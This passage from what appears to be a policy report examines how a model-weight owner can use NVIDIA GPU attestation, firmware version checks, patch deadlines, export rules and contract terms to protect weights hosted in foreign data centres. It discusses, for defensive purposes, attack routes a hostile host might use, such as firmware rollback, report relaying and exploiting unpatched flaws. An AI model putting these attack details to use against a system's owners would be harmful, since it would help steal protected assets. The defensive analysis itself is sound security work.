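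The check can also fail when the host is honest. NVIDIA can permanently disable a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU, which changes the GPU's measurements. Drivers before 550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so attestation fails. The VM's owner can fix this by installing a newer driver in the VM.

### How NVIDIA revokes a version

NVIDIA can revoke the certificate on a RIM. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the driver or VBIOS that the RIM describes is then no longer usable, and the customer has to switch to another version. NVIDIA can also revoke a GPU's own certificate, in which case it recommends a replacement.

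Revocation would work like a minimum version if NVIDIA revoked every vulnerable release promptly. In its attestation guides, NVIDIA doesn't promise this or give a deadline, so an owner can't tell how long a version with a known flaw will keep passing attestation.

NVIDIA also uses a temporary status, "certificate hold", for pre-release drivers. Its remote verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), accepted drivers with this status by default until 5 December 2024. Since then, customers have had to request this explicitly, which a weight owner has no reason to do in production.

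A random number also stops the host from hiding a revocation by replaying an old reply from the revocation service. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results a verifier can return, has an entry for whether the reply contained the right number. However, NVIDIA offers software that caches RIMs and revocation data, and its *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allows a local cache and lists the platform operator among those responsible for it. As with Intel's collateral, the owner should run its own cache or get the data directly from NVIDIA.

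### Setting a minimum version

NRAS returns the driver and VBIOS versions in a signed result, so the owner's key server can compare them with the minimum versions it requires. Two details make this check easy to get wrong.

First, software has to compare version numbers part by part. Driver 580.95.05 is older than 580.159.03, but an alphabetical comparison would put it later because 9 comes after 1. VBIOS numbers also contain hexadecimal digits.

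As with AMD's processors, the minimum depends on the model. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, from July 2026, lists VBIOS 96.00.DA.00.0C for the H100 and 96.00.DA.00.11 for the H200. These are release numbers, not SVNs, so a higher number does not necessarily mean a security fix. A short list of approved versions for each model is therefore safer than a single minimum.

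NVIDIA's configuration template is a poor guide to minimum secure versions. It specifies driver "580+", which includes releases with CVE-2026-24187. It also lists AMD SEV-SNP firmware "1.55+", which does not guarantee release 1.55.59, where AMD fixed the microcode-signature flaw on the EPYC 9005. The template labels the EPYC 9555, a 9005-family chip, as "Genoa", so an owner who relied on that label would look up the minimum for the 9004 family. The template is meant to record a working configuration, and the owner has to add the security requirements.

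### Can a host reinstall old GPU firmware?

Gu and colleagues assume that a hostile host can rewrite the VBIOS. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature, but as on the CPU, a signature check alone doesn't block an old release. The GPU would also need to store a minimum version, for example in fuses or a protected counter.

NVIDIA's documents don't make clear whether its GPUs have hardware protection against firmware rollback. Its compatibility matrix says that a Hopper server with firmware package 1.8.0 or later does not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. That could mean that the hardware refuses the old package, or only that NVIDIA won't help a customer who installs it. The matrix doesn't mention fuses or a counter. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a chapter called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", so a host can probably downgrade at least some of the server's components.

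A weight owner should assume that rollback is possible and check the VBIOS version in each new report. The host would probably have to reset the GPU to start an old VBIOS. In confidential mode, a reset erases the GPU's memory and ends its encrypted session with the VM. The weights are at risk if software in the VM then reconnects and copies them back without checking the GPU again. The owner can prevent this by having the VM request a new GPU report after every reset.

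### Does the GPU's signing key change with its firmware?

AMD uses versioned keys to stop flawed firmware from signing as a newer version. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 also derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and measurements of certain firmware, but the design differs from AMD's:

| | AMD EPYC | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|
| What the signing key depends on | Chip secret and firmware version numbers | Chip secret and fingerprints of certain firmware |
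| Who certifies the signing key | AMD's server | The GPU, using a permanent key that NVIDIA has certified |
| What the certificate contains | Version numbers | A firmware identifier |
| Can newer firmware compute older keys? | Yes | Not documented |

This resembles the alternative Shen and Qin discussed for AMD, in which the firmware's contents determine the key. If a host took control of old GPU firmware, it should be able to sign only with that firmware's key, and the certificate would contain the old identifier.

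To use this protection, a verifier has to know which identifiers belong to firmware with the fix. NVIDIA's list of results includes a check that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report, but the two could also match on a GPU with old firmware. The list doesn't include the identifier itself or a minimum for it, and the guides don't explain whether NRAS checks that the identifier belongs to the reported VBIOS and driver versions.

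It is also unclear which firmware affects the key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU loads the first part of the GSP firmware before it derives the key. That firmware comes with the driver, so changing the VBIOS might not change the key. NVIDIA may have stronger protections than it describes, but a weight owner can't confirm that a GPU's firmware is as hard to misreport as a recent AMD processor's.

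### Linking the GPU to the confidential VM

The CPU and GPU produce separate reports, and different services may check them. In Intel's arrangement, Trust Authority checks the TDX quote and NRAS checks the GPU. If both pass, the owner knows that a good VM and a good GPU exist, but not that they are in the same server. A host could still try to combine a report from one server's CPU with one from another server's GPU.

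The VM's software has to connect the CPU's report to the GPU's. The CPU's report shows that the VM contains the approved driver and GPU-checking software. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and use it to derive the keys that encrypt their traffic. The checking software then requests the GPU's report, and the VM marks the GPU as ready only if the report passes. The VM can also put a fingerprint of the GPU's report in the field of the CPU's report that the VM fills in, so that the remote owner has the approved software's confirmation of which GPU it is using.

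A host might still forward the VM's request to a patched GPU while the VM sends the weights to an old one. To prevent this, the GPU's report has to be tied to the encrypted session. Gu and colleagues tested how data moves between the VM and the GPU, but did not test this kind of relay attack.

Because the VM does the checking, a flaw on either side can expose the weights:

| What is out of date | What the host may be able to do |
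|---|---|
| CPU firmware | Read the weights in the VM, steal the session keys, or make the VM accept a bad GPU |
| VBIOS | Use a firmware flaw to reach the weights in GPU memory |
| GPU driver | Use a driver flaw, if the host can reach it from outside the VM |

Outdated CPU firmware is the most serious of these, and new GPU firmware wouldn't help. Attacks such as Fabricked already exist, and Gu and colleagues note that a compromised VM undermines the GPU's protection too.

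Researchers know less about attacks on the GPU itself. On an H100, Gu and colleagues found that some control data in shared memory was unencrypted and that a host could reorder or omit certain commands. They also found 1,042 control-register fields that the host could still read in confidential mode. They did not report recovering any weights, but this is weak evidence that no worse flaw exists, because much of NVIDIA's firmware is secret and they could test only one GPU at a time.

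### Servers with several GPUs

A large model may need all eight GPUs in a server. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, a fast connection that runs through chips called NVSwitches. *Confidential LLM Inference* notes that H100s don't encrypt this traffic. For Hopper servers, NVIDIA (2025) offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one VM all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. At that time, NVIDIA's release notes listed only single-GPU use for Blackwell. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Blackwell systems that also encrypt NVLink traffic.

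Such a server has many other components with their own firmware. NVIDIA's July 2026 update for the DGX H100 lists more than a dozen, including power supplies and disks. Only some of them appear in attestation:

| Component | Can a verifier check it? |
|---|---|
| GPU VBIOS and driver | Yes, in each GPU's report |
| NVSwitch | Yes, in a separate report |
| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards, BlueField-3 cards and NVLink6 switches | Yes, but the owner has to request and check their reports as well |
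| Baseboard management controller (BMC) and the GPU tray's own management controller | Not in the GPU results |
| PCIe switches, retimers (chips that boost signals) and external root-of-trust chips | Not in the GPU results |

NRAS has been able to check several GPUs and NVSwitches together since August 2024. GPU results can list the physical links from each GPU to the switches, which should help a verifier confirm that the GPUs are connected to the switches it has checked. On a Hopper server, the owner should insist on the switch reports because data travels between GPUs unencrypted.

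For network devices, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar system of signed reference measurements. Old firmware on a network card should not expose the weights if the VM encrypts everything it sends. NVIDIA's confidential modes for Hopper don't support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* describe downgrades below version 40.45.1020 as "not supported", which again doesn't show whether the card would refuse them.

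The BMC lets an administrator control the server remotely, even when its operating system is off. Under NVIDIA's template, the deployer compares the server's BIOS and management firmware with a list of expected versions. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns the recording of firmware versions to the server supplier and the platform operator. A remote owner gets no signed report of these versions and has to trust what the host says.

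Confidential computing is designed to withstand a hostile BMC, so this gap is less serious than it looks. The BMC can't read encrypted traffic, but it can change GPU settings and may give the host a way to install old firmware. The owner should therefore focus on checking the GPUs and switches, where a rollback would do harm.

### A combined policy

The key server can run this policy for a Hopper server with eight GPUs. The policy extends `decide`, the earlier CPU policy. The VM collects the GPU and switch reports before it requests the CPU's report.

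```
APPROVED_VBIOS =
    H100:  96.00.DA.00.0C
    H200:  96.00.DA.00.11
APPROVED_NVSWITCH = 96.10.73.00.01

release_key(cpu_report, gpu_reports, switch_reports, random_number):
    REJECT if decide(cpu_report, random_number) rejects
    REJECT if the CPU report does not contain a fingerprint of
              all the GPU and switch reports
    REJECT unless there are 8 different GPUs and 4 different switches

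    for each GPU and switch:
        REJECT if NVIDIA's checks fail
        REJECT if the report does not contain random_number
        REJECT if any certificate is revoked or on hold
        REJECT if the revocation reply is not fresh

    for each GPU:
        REJECT if debug mode is on or secure boot is off
        REJECT if its VBIOS is not approved for this model
        REJECT if its driver has a known flaw

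    for each switch:
        REJECT if its firmware is not APPROVED_NVSWITCH
    RELEASE the key, encrypted for this VM
```

The CPU report's custom field is short, so the VM would combine the random number, its public key and the other fingerprints into a single hash. The key server can recompute that hash from the evidence it receives.

The approved versions come from NVIDIA's July 2026 release, which NVIDIA says contains no fixes for the GPU tray. An owner could therefore accept slightly older versions for a while without necessarily accepting a known flaw. NVIDIA estimates that updating the GPU tray from the previous release takes about 11 minutes, so installation time alone does little to justify a long delay.

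The owner also has to remove old entries from the approved list. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises keeping the measurements of earlier VM images in case a new image causes problems. If those measurements stay on the list, the host can start an earlier image with a vulnerable driver and still receive the key. The owner can keep them in a separate archive and approve one again only if it needs to return to that image.

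## What patching rules should a weight owner set for a foreign host?

After choosing which CPU and GPU versions to approve, an owner must decide when to stop accepting the old ones. If it cuts off unpatched machines soon after a flaw is disclosed, an honest host still waiting for a BIOS update can no longer run the model, but waiting gives a hostile host longer to use the flaw. If a host can exploit the flaw by itself, the owner should cut off unpatched machines immediately and have somewhere else to run the model. For most other flaws, the owner can wait several weeks.

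### What a deadline costs

Suppose the host installs a fix T days after disclosure, and the owner's cut-off is D days after disclosure. At the cut-off, the weights leave every machine that hasn't proved it has the fix. Then:

- Exposure = min(T, D) days
- Outage = max(0, T − D) days

The table uses 37 days for a fast host and 329 days for a slow one, the shortest and longest of the manufacturers' median delays for Intel microcode. Those delays don't include installation time, so they only illustrate the range.

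| Host | Cut-off on day 14 | Cut-off on day 60 | Cut-off on day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches on day 37 | 14 days exposed, 23 days without service | 37 days exposed, no outage | 37 days exposed, no outage |
| Patches on day 329 | 14 days exposed, 315 days without service | 60 days exposed, 269 days without service | 329 days exposed, no outage |
| Never patches | 14 days exposed, then no service | 60 days exposed, then no service | 365 days exposed, then no service |

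If a host eventually patches, its exposure and outage add up to T, the time it takes to patch. For the slow host, moving the cut-off from day 60 to day 14 removes 46 days of exposure and adds 46 days of outage. Only a faster patch reduces the total, so an owner gains more from choosing a host that patches quickly than from adjusting the cut-off.

The formulas assume that the weights leave the host at the cut-off. This is reasonable if the host is honest or the owner hasn't sent the model yet. But a hostile host can pause the VM before it deletes anything, so the cut-off may come too late to protect weights already on the machine.

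Days of exposure are also an imperfect measure of risk. A host can copy a key in well under a second, so the risk depends mainly on whether it has a working exploit before the cut-off. If it needs 21 days to develop one, a 14-day cut-off prevents the theft, but a 60-day cut-off is no better than a 365-day one. None of these cut-offs prevents the theft if researchers publish working exploit code on the day of disclosure.

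### What immediate suspension would have cost

The dates of past flaws give a rough idea of how much service an owner would lose by suspending machines on the day of disclosure. AMD's dates are known for five flaws on the EPYC 9004: the microcode-signature flaw, RMPocalypse, StackWarp, Fabricked and Staleus. AMD fixed them with two BIOS packages, in December 2024 and December 2025.

| Days from AMD's package to an updated server | Days without service |
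|---|---|
| 37 | 100 |
| 98 | 210 |
| 329 | 644 |

The middle row uses the median delay for AMD microcode. With the fastest host, only RMPocalypse causes a significant outage, because AMD disclosed it two months before the BIOS package was ready. StackWarp became public during the same outage, and the server already had the fixes for the other three. The slowest host would have been suspended continuously from 3 February 2025 to 9 November 2026.

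These figures may be too high, because hosts could have fixed some of the flaws sooner with separate microcode or firmware. They may also be too low, because they leave out BreakFAST, Mior and Skyfall. Even so, immediate suspension looks hopeless with a host that patches slowly but workable with one that patches quickly, which would have kept running for about 84% of those 21 months.

### Comparing the rules

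| Rule | Effect on an honest host | Effect on a hostile host |
|---|---|---|
| Set the cut-off by severity score | Few interruptions | Gets a long grace period for some very useful flaws |
| Suspend at once for flaws the host can exploit alone | Outage until it installs the fix | Gets no grace period, but may have used the flaw before disclosure |
| Stop new workloads first and running ones later | Capacity shrinks gradually | Keeps access to weights it already has |
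| Rent spare servers | Shorter outage, or none, if a fix exists | Little effect |
| Move the work elsewhere during the gap | Loses income for a while | Loses access to any new weights |

Severity scores are a poor basis for a patching deadline. If an owner gave the host 14 days to patch flaws that score 7 or more and 60 days for the rest, the TDX migration flaw would get 14 days, but Fabricked and StackWarp would get 60.

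The owner would do better to judge a flaw by what a host could do with it. If the host could reach a VM's memory or forge its reports, the owner should check whether its own settings block the attack. An owner who had already forbidden migration and turned off multithreading could probably have kept its machines running despite the TDX migration flaw and StackWarp.

Blocking new workloads before shutting down running ones is less disruptive, because existing VMs continue to serve users. But if a model is already running on 90 unpatched servers, refusing to start it on ten more adds almost no protection, because the host needs to steal only one copy. The rule is most useful for a new model, which the owner should keep off every unpatched machine even if the previous model keeps running there.

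Spare servers help when the fix exists and the host needs time to install it. Suppose an owner needs 100 servers and rents 110. The host patches the ten idle servers first. Once they pass attestation, the owner starts ten VMs on them and shuts down ten on unpatched servers, which the host patches next. At ten servers a day, the owner has 100 patched servers after ten days without losing service. The spare servers add about 10% to the rent.

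During those ten days, though, some VMs still run on vulnerable machines. If the flaw is serious enough for immediate suspension, the host has to finish the rotation before disclosure.

Spare servers may be more useful if they use different hardware, because spares of the same model would be waiting for the same BIOS update. When AMD disclosed RMPocalypse, the BIOS package was ready for the EPYC 9005 but not for the EPYC 9004, so an owner with equal numbers of each could have patched the 9005 servers and kept half its service running.

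Moving the work to another data centre protects the weights best, but the owner has to pay for capacity it rarely uses. It could reduce that cost by running a smaller service until the host patches its servers, or by running a less valuable model on those servers in the meantime. Users far from the backup site may get slower answers, and some customers may have promised to keep their data in the country.

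In the Gulf, an owner also needs a backup in case of military attack. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and that Amazon's cloud servers in both countries, offline since early March, were still down when the article appeared in July. An owner that has prepared for an outage of several months can also withstand the downtime that a strict patching rule might cause.

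### How governments set patch deadlines

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian federal agencies to patch according to risk. The directive, BOD 26-04, uses four questions. Can outsiders reach the machine from the internet? Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities? Can an attacker automate the whole attack? Does the attack give total or only partial control? Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains the resulting deadlines:

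| Deadline | Which flaws |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for an earlier break-in | Known exploitation and total control |
| 3 days | Certain other dangerous combinations, such as an exposed machine and an automated attack that gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws with known exploitation, and several without |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an automated attack on an unexposed machine that gives partial control |
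| Next major upgrade or rebuild | None of the four risk factors |

Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for the US government, applies matching rules to cloud providers from the same day. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

Most organisations take much longer than three days to patch. CyberScoop quotes CISA officials as saying that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. With a three-day cut-off, a host that took 43 days would be without the model for 40. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". But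 CISA sets a three-day deadline for only a few flaws. At one large agency it examined, 1% of the flaws had that deadline, and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

Many of the flaws that matter most to a weight owner probably wouldn't fall into the three-day group either. Nobody has reported an attacker using Fabricked, so it shouldn't be in the catalogue, and a well-run data centre doesn't expose its hypervisors to the internet. Fabricked would probably have a deadline of 14 days or longer. Like severity scores, the questions are based on the assumption that the attacker starts outside. A flaw also enters the catalogue only after somebody notices an attack, and a host can easily hide one.

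FedRAMP also lets a provider delay the full fix if it first makes the flaw unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically. This is sensible when the provider is honest, but it does not protect a weight owner against the provider itself.

The owner should still borrow the idea of checking for an earlier break-in, although this is difficult to do abroad. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes CISA's advice to save the contents of a machine's memory within the first 24 hours, before they are lost when the power goes off. In a foreign data centre, the host would have to collect this evidence, and a BIOS fix requires a reboot, which would destroy it. If a VM ran on a machine with a flaw like Fabricked after the flaw was disclosed, the owner should assume that the host may have the weights.

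According to Wiley, the guidance also doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. A weight owner needs a rule for these, as RMPocalypse showed. The simplest rule is to treat a missing patch like an uninstalled one. The host can exploit the flaw in either case, so the owner should remove the weights from the host even if the delay is entirely the vendor's fault.

### What changes when the host is abroad

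A verifier can check an attestation report from anywhere, but distance affects how quickly an honest host can patch and how the owner can respond to a dishonest one.

Inspection is harder to arrange. An inspector on site can read the flash chip directly and compare its contents with the manufacturer's BIOS image. This could reveal an old bootloader on an EPYC 7003, whose reports the host can forge. But the inspector learns only what was on the chip that day, and the host can postpone the visit. During a war, the owner may not want to send anybody.

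The owner could instead keep staff on site to install updates. The staff might notice if somebody opened a server, and if the host is honest, they would shorten T by removing the host's excuses and internal delays. But they would work under local law in a building the host controls. The host could lock them out, and the owner would then have to treat every machine there as unpatched.

Support from the server maker can also be slower abroad, particularly if the host buys through a reseller. The owner could avoid this by buying the servers itself and holding the support contracts with the server maker and NVIDIA. It would then get firmware directly and know the day each update became available, so the host couldn't claim to be waiting for one.

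If the owner learned of a vulnerability early, under an embargo, it could quietly move the weights away before disclosure. But suddenly demanding one update could alert a hostile host that the update fixes something important.

A government may also order the host to leave certain servers unpatched and forbid it to tell anyone. A contract offers little protection, since the host would break the law by honouring it. A lawsuit would be slow and might have to be heard in the host country's courts, and no realistic payment would cover the loss of a leading model. The weight owner can withhold the key without going to court, and this works the same way whether the host is unwilling to patch or isn't allowed to.

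If a contract lasts longer than the chip vendor's support, the host has to replace the servers and may need permission to import new ones. The owner should agree on a replacement date well before support ends, and decide in advance to remove its weights on that date even if the new servers haven't arrived.

### What export rules and public agreements require

The US government can use export rules to make firmware updates abroad a condition of selling the chips, but the most relevant current rule doesn't mention firmware, patching or model weights. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), effective from 10 July, lets certain organisations in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a licence. They include government agencies, the AI companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

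The US keeps some influence because its approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives further notice. The department could make patching a condition of renewal. The US also has an export control officer in the UAE, but the officer's job is to stop people diverting goods and doesn't include checking whether servers are up to date.

Earlier shipments had stricter terms that aren't public. When the Commerce Department approved NVIDIA chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain in late 2025, it required both to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which may have included patch deadlines. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing these requirements so that other companies know what to expect. According to Just Security, G42 can now buy chips and host leading AI models without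 meeting them, and the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf than before.

The most detailed public terms date from January 2025, when BIS, the US agency in charge of export controls, set conditions for foreign data centres that wanted a general approval to receive AI chips. Some of them bear on weight theft:

| Condition | How far it helps against a host that withholds patches |
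|---|---|
| Meet the controls for FedRAMP High, the programme's strictest level, with an outside audit every year | An auditor could find old firmware, but the host could leave it in place for months between audits |
| Detect and defeat tampering with software and hardware | Covers illicit changes, but doesn't clearly cover a failure to update |
| Store advanced model weights on devices that no other organisation uses | Keeps out other tenants but not the host |
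| Limit how fast data can leave through any interface that gives access to the weights | Does little if the host already has the encrypted files and needs only a 32-byte key |
| Vet staff and have a programme against insider threats | Helps against a dishonest employee but not a dishonest company |

The conditions don't name a minimum firmware version, a patch deadline or attestation. They do cover patching in general terms, because the NIST catalogue behind FedRAMP's controls requires organisations to install security updates for firmware. But a host could argue that this requirement lets it delay fixing a flaw with a low severity score.

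It is also doubtful whether these conditions bind anyone today. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that they were still in the federal code in August 2026. But according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the government has scrapped the worldwide licence requirements introduced with them, although those also remain in the code. An owner can use the text as a starting point for its own contract, but shouldn't rely on the government to enforce it.

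Future standards may be more specific. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, ranks threats to firmware integrity among the most significant for AI data centres. It also describes a "Trust Dilemma" in which users, model owners and operators each need protection from the others. The draft is voluntary, but earlier NIST publications have become contract requirements for companies (Wiley, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026).

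For now, the patching rules have to come from the contract between the owner and the host. Companies that have already agreed to host models in the Gulf may have private terms on firmware.

### Terms for a contract

An owner could start with the deadlines below, counted from public disclosure. The exact numbers are judgement calls, and an owner with plenty of backup capacity could shorten them.

| Type of flaw | Stop sending keys | Shut down running VMs |
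|---|---|---|
| The host can use it alone to reach a VM's memory or forge its reports | Immediately | Immediately |
| The same, but the owner's settings block the attack | Immediately for VMs without those settings, after 30 days for the rest | Immediately for VMs without those settings, after 30 days for the rest |
| It could help a host prepare an attack but doesn't reach the VM | After 30 days | After 60 days |
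| It can only interrupt service | At the next planned upgrade | No deadline |

The first row applies even if no fix exists. The third would cover the four lesser TDX flaws.

The contract should also set a deadline that doesn't depend on disclosure. For example, the host might have to install every firmware release within 30 days of the server maker publishing it, whether or not anyone has explained what it fixes. This would have covered AMD's December 2025 package, which mostly fixed flaws that were still secret. On AMD servers, the host should have to commit the update as well as install it.

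If the owner has to pay for suspended servers, its managers will be tempted to approve exceptions. Withholding the fee for every suspended day gives the host a reason to patch quickly, but the host will charge more to cover delays that the chip vendor causes. A fair compromise is to stop paying for suspended servers once the host has had the fix for 30 days, and to share the cost of any earlier suspension.

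These terms are mainly for honest hosts, which will respond to deadlines and fees. A hostile host may sign the contract and accept the losses if it wants the model badly enough.

### Is a strict policy enough?

Supporters of confidential computing can point out that a strict verifier doesn't need the host's cooperation, because a host that refuses to patch doesn't get the next key. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), another NIST draft, describes a prototype that encrypts an AI model and releases the key only to a VM that passes attestation. It concludes that this significantly reduces the risk from the cloud operator's software "when the platform is patched and its configuration is verified through attestation". On this view, the host's nationality matters little, because a foreign server with current firmware is as safe from software attacks as a domestic one.

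The argument is persuasive for known software flaws, because without attestation the owner would have only the host's word that it had patched anything. But Bartock and colleagues, one of whom works for Intel, claim only a reduced risk. Their condition is hard to meet, because a platform can have every patch that the owner knows to require and still contain a flaw under embargo.

Others would choose where to send the weights based on who runs the data centre, as BIS did in its 2025 conditions. Operators with the general approval could store advanced weights in approved countries. Elsewhere, they could use only facilities owned or operated by a company from an approved country, and they could never store the weights in the countries under the strictest controls. Physical attacks are a technical reason to be cautious about who runs the facility. Rezabek and colleagues think chip makers are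 unlikely to extend their threat models to cover such attacks, because this would require new designs.

Keeping weights at home has drawbacks as well. Users abroad may get slower service, and the owner gives up cheap energy abroad and foreign customers who want local hosting. A domestic data centre can also have a dishonest employee or a hacked hypervisor. An owner that moved its weights home and stopped checking firmware could be less safe than one that kept them abroad and used a strict verifier.

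The two sides disagree more about the attacker than about the technology. A strict policy is probably enough if the host is a commercial company that might be careless, or might cheat if it were easy, because such a company has little reason to study secret flaws or attach devices to its own servers. A government that wants the model and can direct the host has the resources to do both, and a patch deadline would not prevent either.

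For that second kind of host, an owner should send only models whose theft it could tolerate, such as a smaller model or one that competitors have already matched. The strict deadlines would still help, because they would force the host to use a secret flaw or a physical attack instead of a published exploit.
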